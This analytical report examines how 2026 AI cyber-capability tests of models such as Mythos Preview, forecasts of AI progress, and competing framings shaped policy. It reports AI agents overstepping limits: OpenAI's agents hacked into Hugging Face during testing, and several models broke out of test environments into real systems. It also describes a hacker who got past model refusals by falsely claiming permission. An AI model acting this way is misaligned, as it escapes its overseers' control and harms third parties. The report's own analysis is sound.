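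Testers also count success in different ways. AISI reports the average success rate per attempt on its exercises. According to Epoch AI's notes on the benchmarks it used, OpenAI counts a task in one set of professional-level exercises as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent. It scores 20% by the first method and 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%, by the second. The higher figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the lower one if a single failure would get them caught.

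### From a test network to a real one

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable business systems on its own once it had network access. The test networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the tests did not penalize the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

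A test without defenders gives a lower bound on what the model can do when nobody is defending. It doesn't give one for success against a bank with a security team, which could be higher or lower than the test score. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that officials should treat the evaluations as a floor, because more computing power and purpose-built attack tools would improve performance. That's a good argument about poorly defended systems, but a much weaker one about well-defended ones, where the lack of defenders in the test might affect the result more than the lack of those tools.

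AISI also usually measures what a model can do with its safeguards off. It reported that in a later test it switched off the developers' filters to bring out the model's underlying capabilities, and noted that the public does not get models in this form. An official deciding whether a released product is dangerous needs a separate estimate of how well its filters work.

Evidence about how AI performs in real conditions is better for defenders than for attackers. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search their own public code. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each. The findings included critical weaknesses, although the teams already knew about some of the problems and had other protections in place. The participants concluded that the choice of model mattered less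 than how people used it, and that the best results still relied heavily on human experts.

Early commercial users had similar experiences. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* reported that the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 bugs using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but that about 30% of the models' reports were false alarms. Using the models well takes expertise, but Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, told Axios that attackers would not face the same learning curve, because knowing how to exploit software is their job.

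### From ability to harm

How much harm a model adds depends on how much it helps attackers and how quickly defenders respond. In the case of banks, Bloomberg noted that none of Anthropic's published examples was specifically about a financial institution. The closest was a browser attack that could let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. The warning to bank chiefs therefore relied on an inference from flaws in general software to danger for the financial system. The inference is reasonable because banks run on general software, but nobody had tested it.

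Many security practitioners thought policymakers were taking this step too quickly. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep. He called the model "a real technical advance" but argued that the known facts did not justify the response. A researcher with early access told the publication that AI had already been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking the flaws, ranking them and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, said that most threats still did not use AI and that some ransomware attacks already took less than an hour.

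These points support two different conclusions. If attackers already succeed without AI, a better model may add little. But if defenders already have more flaws than they can fix, a model that finds still more could do a lot of damage if attackers used it. IAPS favours the second conclusion, citing a survey of 150 organisations running industrial systems in which only 15% applied patches monthly or more often. I would want to know how many attackers are limited by a shortage of flaws to exploit, rather than of time or people, which none of the test scores measure.

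*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a lone hacker of doubtful skill who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. He often gave only vague instructions, and when a model objected, he claimed to have permission for the work. His success is evidence that AI gives real help to weak attackers. It also makes Mythos Preview look less special, because he used models that were publicly available months earlier.

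### Was Mythos Preview a leap?

Sceptics had a stronger argument than general doubts about hype, which was that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as AISI's first result for Mythos. The security expert Bruce Schneier went further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), writing that the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true". He also objected that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust.

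Epoch AI's review, published on 11 June, separates finding flaws from writing exploits. For exploits, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

According to the review, the models had looked equal because some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview and many used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Harder tests showed a difference. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview achieved the most serious level of compromise on 21 of 41 browser flaws in one new benchmark, while no other model did so on any of them with the same standard tools. Cheng and colleagues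 work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the academics who built the benchmark checked the results and transcripts.

The absence of a catastrophe is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-5.5 had been out for only a few weeks and attackers need time to build new tools into their operations.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded vulnerabilities rated high or critical were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But spending on the search rose at the same time, with Project Glasswing alone offering up to $100 million in credits. May's count was about 3.6 times the baseline, so if the organisations also spent 3.6 times as much, an older model that found flaws at the same rate per dollar could have produced the whole increase.

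The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, provided something closer to a controlled test, because they had already used several AI tools on the code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was more advanced than the earlier tools. Later in the year, a maintainer of radare2, a code-analysis tool, had the opposite experience, which he describes in *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). He had already fixed the bugs that an OpenAI programme found when Anthropic's scanner sent 372 more reports, and he spotted no false positives among them. He gave some of the credit to his own prompt and to Anthropic's testing software, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution.

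Schneier's denial was about finding flaws, and the evidence in Epoch AI's review does not refute it. The review does support Anthropic's claim of a jump in writing exploits, the ability that worried the company most. Epoch AI's researchers think Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. That would help practitioners, who said they were short of time to check and rank flaws.

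### What officials did in the meantime

Bessent and Powell met the bank chiefs on 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement and before AISI had published anything about the model. On 10 April Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". The Bank of Canada met Canada's major banks the same day. Bloomberg cited a Telegraph report that the Bank of England would meet senior bank and insurance executives to discuss their preparations. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Evaluation* later reported that Anthropic had scheduled a briefing with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally.

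The available evidence probably justified these meetings. A bank loses little by checking its defences if the warning turns out to be exaggerated, so even a fairly low probability of danger is enough reason to ask. The banks also didn't need to know whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5, because they would have to fix the same flaws either way. The same evidence would be a much weaker basis for a disruptive measure aimed at specific models, such as the US order that withdrew two Claude models in June.

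News coverage soon lost AISI's careful wording. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* turned AISI's uncertainty about well-defended systems into a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* went the other way, putting "unprecedented" in its headline although AISI's post does not use the word. Depending on the article, the same ten runs could have reassured or alarmed a reader. Computer Weekly reported that the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, cited AISI's tests when she warned that AI models were becoming able to do hacking work that once required rare expertise. Her description fits the results but omits the fact that the tests had no defenders.

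In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and sophistication of cyber threats. Uren takes their call to action to mean that governments can no longer confine AI's cyber capabilities to well-meaning users. He concludes that governments should concentrate on strengthening defences, because capable open-weight models will make restrictions on frontier models pointless.

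Restrictions can still gain time. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Open models might take longer than 4 to 7 months to match Mythos Preview if it was well ahead of the trend.

It is hard to measure how well defenders used the time. Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects by 22 May and knew of patches for 97 of them, according to a dashboard notice quoted on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a tally by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 reported findings by November, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws whose catalogue entries credited Anthropic.

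The low number of fixes is a problem for a programme meant to protect software, but it is poor evidence that the model is weak, because fixes also depend on how much time maintainers have. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that the public figures cover only open-source projects and miss whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. Anthropic (2026) lowered three of the totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates. Even accurate reports can be more than a project can handle. For example, one person maintains radare2 as a hobby, and its security policy calls for disclosing and fixing every known vulnerability within 24 hours.

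## How forecasts of AI progress enter policy

Tests measure models that already exist, so anyone planning for later models has to forecast what they will do. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed the main forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. (Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it.) They found that the field is young and that nobody has a track record in forecasting AGI itself, because those forecasts can't be scored until AGI arrives.

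### Extending a trend

The simplest forecasting method assumes that something that has been growing steadily will keep growing at the same rate. AISI does this for hacking. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set, then finds the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. If that length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months.

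In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it expected to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours requires about five doublings, which would take 39 months at the first rate and 23 months at the second. An official who had planned around the first estimate would have 16 months less to prepare.

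Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with a small token budget. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, partly because the models had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. The upward trend is more certain than its rate. The pre-Mythos estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out any one model, and AISI calculated a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's separate data on software tasks.

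Extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction". It still tracks the rate of growth to help governments prepare, and works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises businesses.

By June, official warnings cited the pace of AI progress. The Five Eyes agencies said that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years", according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). That is a good reason to review security plans more often. The CBS News headline *AI on pace to bypass cybersecurity systems in months, not years* goes further and forecasts that AI will defeat actual defences. In May, AISI had said that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular threshold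 or how it would perform against defended systems.

The models have kept improving since then. In December, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. The same month, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026) said that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

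### Asking people

Forecasting AI progress by surveying researchers assumes that the people closest to the technology know where it is going. In 2023, researchers' median estimate of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, according to Sarma and colleagues. The median in a survey the year before was 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, the median was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which might explain some of the 69-year gap between the two 2023 estimates, but much of it probably comes from the wording of the questions. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI found that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts.

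Expert opinion often reaches officials second-hand. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) gives two examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used surveys in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to argue that human-level machine intelligence was likely by mid-century, and the book later influenced Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk. In June 2023, less than two weeks after prominent researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed steps towards global AI governance. He said that "scientists and experts" had called on the world to act. Fisher and Severini object that he presented a deeply divided field as united.

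Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms score forecasts, so they can show who has been right before. Relying on them for long-term, vague questions assumes that skill at short-term, well-defined ones carries over. On the platform Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues think such dates are probably too early for most definitions of AGI, because platforms need definitions that can be checked, and those are easier to meet. Scoring also doesn't guarantee agreement. In one tournament, AI-risk experts and superforecasters, people with exceptional records on ordinary questions, still disagreed substantially after months of structured discussion.

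Good forecasts of ordinary questions are becoming easier to get. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points.

### Models and scenarios

Other forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, often by comparison with the brain, and then estimate when developers will be able to afford it. The best-known model, by Ajeya Cotra, gave a median forecast of around 2050 when she published it in 2020. Analyses with newer data put the date around 2030. The method's assumptions are easy to inspect, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes to the biological assumptions can move the forecast by decades.

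A scenario describes one possible future in detail. *AI 2027*, which a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, describes a path from the models of the time to AI systems that automate AI research. Scenarios are useful to defence planners because they don't require agreement on a probability, and planners often prepare for attacks they consider unlikely. But the detail can make one path seem more probable than it is. When RAND ran crisis exercises about AGI in 2024, participants' recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

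Companies also send forecasts directly to governments. In March 2025, Anthropic told a US government consultation on the AI Action Plan that it expected powerful AI systems in late 2026 or early 2027. A developer knows more than outsiders about its unreleased models, but it also benefits if officials believe its product will soon be very important.

### What should trigger a response

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people often treat as one and call "the arrival of AGI". First a capability exists, probably inside one company. Then businesses and the public use it widely. Later it changes productivity, employment or the balance of power. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

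Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to demonstrated capability before a model is widely deployed. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, because a thief or an insider could misuse it before the company sells it. Job policies can respond to effects that economists observe, although governments need years to build retraining programmes and benefit systems.

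This seems right for pathogens, where one misuse could be catastrophic. It is less clear for hacking, where a new capability may not help attackers much if defenders have it too or if real networks are hard to exploit. Sarma and colleagues accept that such barriers matter. Another difficulty is that somebody has to demonstrate the capability. Governments need access to unreleased models to do that, and AISI's experiments with token budgets showed how easily a test with a small budget can miss what a model can do, so a company that tested less thoroughly would trigger fewer measures.

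The rule doesn't remove the need for forecasts either. A government that waits for a capability to be demonstrated before it hires testers will learn about it late. Sarma and colleagues therefore want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines when they build testing capacity. They also present two arguments against giving short timelines too much weight. The first is that premature regulation does harm that is hard to see, since nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. The second is that people can justify almost any precaution by imagining a bad enough catastrophe. These arguments apply more strongly to restrictions on models than to a testing laboratory, which would be useful even if progress slowed.

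### Two camps and three questions

Fisher and Severini doubt that technical expertise can settle whether AI will transform society. They argue that the disagreement comes mostly from beliefs about history and technological change. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics", and divide each camp again:

- Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, argues that each technology levels off but that its successors grow faster, so progress as a whole accelerates towards a merger of human and machine intelligence in the 2040s.
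- Weak transformationalists, such as Bostrom, think it is likely but depends on conditions that might fail.
- Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts, but with different models. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's long-standing critic, expects growth to follow an S-curve, which rises quickly and then flattens near a natural limit.
- Strong sceptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu limited his estimates of AI's effects to ten years.

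The camps disagree about whether intelligence without biology is possible and whether people would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and whether innovation will accelerate, hold steady or stagnate. Fisher and Severini treat the last question as a race between new ideas and new bottlenecks. Sceptics can point to a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which suggests that research productivity halves about every 13 years. At that rate, research effort would have to double every 13 years to sustain the same pace of discovery. AI systems that do research might supply that effort, but the camps disagree about whether they will.

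Forecasters who expect growth to continue and those who expect it to level off have both made predictions that failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and predicted that technological progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of people, though he called the figure notional. In the United States, the share is now about 92%.

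Fisher and Severini are persuasive about forecasts that look decades ahead, but their argument is weaker for the forecasts officials use most. AISI's trend needs to last only another year or two to matter to a bank, whether or not the software attacking the bank is truly intelligent. Such a forecast still assumes that recent growth will continue, but that assumption can be checked within months.

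### How recent forecasts turned out

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
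| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of METR tasks completed with 80% success, by end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
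| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many of his forecasts were about halfway between the faster and slower trends. He had also misread how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly. (This only works for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double.)

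The seven misses in the table are not independent evidence, because the same few models produced most of the results. One unexpected acceleration would have made nearly all the forecasts too low. The same problem affects a larger claim by Sarma and colleagues. They treat the move towards earlier AGI dates as one of the more robust signals because it appears across several independent methods, but they acknowledge that forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Officials should therefore be careful about simply adjusting new forecasts to correct for past underestimates. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier AI companies by the end of 2026, for example, may turn out too high.

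A different selection of forecasts gives a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the most prominent public predictions, had resolved five by August, four of them as misses. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year. The two records are mostly compatible, since Todd also found company leaders too optimistic and suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. A pass-or-fail list also counts a prediction that came true six months late the same as one that never came true.

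### What the evidence settled

By late 2026, some of the questions that divided forecasters in early 2025 had answers. The faster trend had continued, at least into late 2026, so those who expected an early slowdown were wrong. AI systems had also moved beyond problems with known answers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Solving an open problem is better evidence than a benchmark score because nobody could have leaked the solution beforehand. People had doubted OpenAI's results on the FrontierMath benchmark because the company had funded it and had access to most of its problems and solutions.

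It is still unclear whether AI progress follows an exponential or an S-curve, because the two look almost identical early on. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the limit already reached. If the doubling time starts at 4.7 months, it would be only 5.2 months at a tenth of the limit. AISI's estimate changed by about that much when it left out single models, so AISI could not have detected such a slowdown in its data. At half the limit, the doubling time would be 9.4 months, which would be easy to notice, but less than one doubling would remain. The record since 2024 is therefore evidence against a plateau that has already begun, but provides little evidence about whether one will begin in 2028.

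Evidence has also not helped answer whether something non-biological can be intelligent. Someone who believes that only living things can be intelligent can accept an AI's proof and still deny that the machine understood it.

The economic disagreement is also unresolved. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Economic sceptics take this as evidence that businesses adopt new technology slowly, but people who expect a transformation can point out that electricity took decades to raise factory productivity.

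Forecasters with a good record on benchmarks may not be much better at predicting AI's effects on society. A benchmark has fixed questions and produces an answer within months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes. Effects on society also depend on how firms reorganise, what regulators allow and how the public reacts. An average benchmark score can also hide differences between tasks that matter to an employer. In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did better work on tasks within the model's abilities and substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Sarma and colleagues accordingly rate trends in computing power as a robust signal, and specific AGI dates and forecasts of economic effects as weak ones.

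### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts of AI can also alter what they predict. The standard example of this effect is Moore's Law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. The semiconductor industry planned around this rate, and firms expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind it. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

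Investment in AI may also help forecasts of progress come true. Large technology companies have been spending over $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure because they expect much better models, and the computing power they buy helps produce those models. Sarma and colleagues therefore warn against treating this spending as independent confirmation of the companies' forecasts. A company may also invest only because it fears a competitor will develop better models first.

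Fisher and Severini extend this argument to rivalry between states. They write that if AGI does become inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. This probably overstates the effect of belief, which can attract funding but can't ensure that the research succeeds. Enthusiasm also attracted money to AI in the 1980s, though far less, and human-level AI did not follow. Still, a government that thinks a rival is close to AGI has a reason to speed up its own programme and resist restrictions, whether or not the rival is close.

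Forecasts can change outcomes by changing how people prepare. If the Five Eyes statement persuades enough organisations to repair their systems, fewer attacks will succeed, and critics may later call the warning exaggerated. A forecast of slow progress can lead a government to delay its defences, and then even a modest advance may do more damage. A forecaster's record is therefore harder to interpret when officials acted on the forecasts.

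Conditional forecasts would help officials because they predict what would happen under each policy. Sarma and colleagues think officials have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular action would change it. But conditional forecasts are hard to check. If a government restricts a model, nobody sees what would have happened without the restriction, so only the forecast for the chosen policy can be scored. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, even though the best AI forecasters now match top humans on ordinary questions.

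## How experts, companies and the public compete to define the question

Whoever brings officials a test result or a forecast usually also explains what the problem is. This is framing, which means presenting an issue so that some facts, causes and remedies stand out and others go unnoticed.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing (Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). People who agree on every detail of the attack can still want different responses. Someone who fears human extinction would see machines slipping out of control and want development to stop. Someone worried about China would want the fault fixed quickly so American laboratories can keep going. A cynic would notice that the story made OpenAI's product look powerful. A security engineer might ask for better isolation of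 tests, and a lawyer might ask who compensates the victim.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that such interpretations become politically important when they create coalitions and policy demands. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail can make it fail.

### Five framings

People who worry about extinction claim that AI systems more capable than humans could escape control and kill or permanently disempower humanity. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, take this risk seriously, as do many employees of the leading laboratories. If they are right, the remedy has to apply before such a system exists, because safeguards on a finished product would come too late. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) wants governments to ban superintelligence,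 meaning AI far beyond human ability, without waiting for "another warning shot". The strongest objection is that nobody can test the claim in advance, so it could justify almost any precaution. Supporters of a ban reply that there might be no proof until the catastrophe happens.

People who see AI as a national race care most about the capabilities a rival will soon have, though the rival's current strength is often poorly known. President Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. This view favours light regulation at home and export controls abroad. Companies face similar pressure. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks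 hours after the Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's. The objection to the race framing is that it assumes the rival will show no restraint, and only then does restraint mean losing. In November Trump himself said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, as jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence*.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both groups misjudge what kind of technology AI is. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they accept that it may matter as much as electricity did, but expect its effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a new tool is much use and are slow to trust one where mistakes are dangerous. They favour resilience, making society better at absorbing failures and attacks, over keeping powerful models in a few hands. The best objection is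 that attackers don't adopt technology as slowly as hospitals do, and a hospital's caution about its own AI doesn't protect patients from a criminal's.

Researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender prefer to focus on the harms of systems already in use. They point out that AI often does damage because it works worse than its sellers promise, for example when police arrest the wrong person after a faulty face-recognition match. Their remedies include disclosing training data, protecting workers and holding companies responsible for what their products do. These remedies work well for harms with identifiable victims but would do less about an unprecedented catastrophe. A record of faulty systems is also weak evidence about how capable the next ones will be.

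In the last framing, AI companies exaggerate what their models can do because they profit from the alarm. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported that one expert called Anthropic's warnings about its own AI "pure hype". People who think this want officials to discount the companies' statements, insist on independent tests and be suspicious of any rule that only established companies can afford to follow. But a company can also profit from a warning that is true.

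### From an open letter to the United Nations

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. It included no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

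António Guterres responded on 12 June, saying that experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. The signatories had made a weaker claim, that the two risks deserve similar priority. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1% could reasonably sign that. Guterres also left out the experts who disagreed, such as Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Fisher and Severini had complained about this omission.

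Alongside the comparison, Guterres said he favoured a remedy, an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he was launching a policy brief about online misinformation that day, and he warned that generative AI must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing. His speech therefore also emphasised present harms, although people mainly remember the extinction warning.

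The proposed remedy became milder as more people worked on it. An advisory body that Guterres set up later in 2023 recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue in its final report, rather than an agency. The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in 2025.

Surveys suggest that experts were divided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was about three times the median because a minority gave much higher estimates. In a more recent study, described in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose three top concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Only 26.8% chose weapons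 and cyberattacks, the most popular option, which is about twice the 12.5% expected from random choices.

Experts also disagree about AI's capabilities. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. The following year, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems. An official who had heard only from the second group would have been badly prepared for that result.

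By September 2026, UN officials could cite incidents as well as predictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, had called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety after several models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems.

### Are the warnings marketing?

This suspicion goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs. It released only a version about a twelfth of the full size, saying people might use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. Critics called this a publicity stunt and complained that outside researchers couldn't check the claim. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. By August, two graduate students had built and published their own copy. In November OpenAI released the full model, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so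 far.

Neither side can prove much from the lack of misuse, which might mean that GPT-2 was never dangerous or that few people had yet thought of misusing it. OpenAI had no GPT-2 product to sell in February 2019, but it needed money and talented staff, and attention helps attract both. The delay had few downsides and was easy to reverse.

The argument over Mythos Preview in 2026 was similar, but there was much more to check. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin gives about even odds that they were. He hosts the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation long concerned about AI risk. Soon after the announcement, he described the model in a video as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew that line because iPhones are very hard to break into and Anthropic had not shown that the model could string enough flaws together to take over any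 up-to-date system. The boldest claim here came from a sympathetic outsider rather than the company, a pattern that resembles MacKenzie's certainty trough.

Wiblin still thinks the alarm was justified. Security fixes in Firefox rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, and he estimates that both Mythos and the software Mozilla ran it in contributed a lot. He also points out that if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was equally good, there was more reason to worry, because the ability was spreading faster. The marketing charge tends to conflate the claim that Anthropic's model is better than its rivals' with the claim that the threat is real. Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing the first, but banks have to fix the same flaws whichever model is ahead.

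When a company stands to gain from warning that its model is dangerous, the warning is weaker evidence of danger, but it is not evidence of safety. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. If its maker would issue warnings for 90% of dangerous models and, because warnings attract attention, for 60% of harmless ones, a warning should raise the official's estimate to only about 14%. If the maker would warn about every model, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if the company were more likely to warn about harmless models than dangerous ones, which critics rarely allege.

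Actions that cost the company money can be more informative. If it would delay a profitable release for 60% of dangerous models but only 10% of harmless ones, a delay raises the official's estimate that the model is dangerous from 10% to 40%. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That is better evidence of sincerity than a blog post. But on 1 September the company said it would soon release Astra broadly, initially limiting the most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers. A delay of a few weeks isn't very expensive, and this one also generated headlines about how powerful the model was.

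Several other kinds of evidence would help to separate sincere warnings from promotion:

- Did the company commit itself to claims that others can check later? Anthropic did this with its cryptographic fingerprints of unpublished flaws, and would lose credibility if the flaws turned out to be trivial. OpenAI offered nothing comparable in 2019.
- Do its private statements match its public ones? If the warnings were only marketing, internal documents and employees should be calmer than the press releases.
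- Does it describe the danger in the same way to investors, whom it can be liable for misleading?
- Does it lower its estimate of the danger when the evidence weakens?

That AI companies keep building the models they warn about is weaker evidence of insincerity than it looks. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that both companies did this while preparing to sell shares to the public. A cynical company would do the same, but so would one that sincerely feared a worse company would take the lead. One researcher told Fortune (2026) that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

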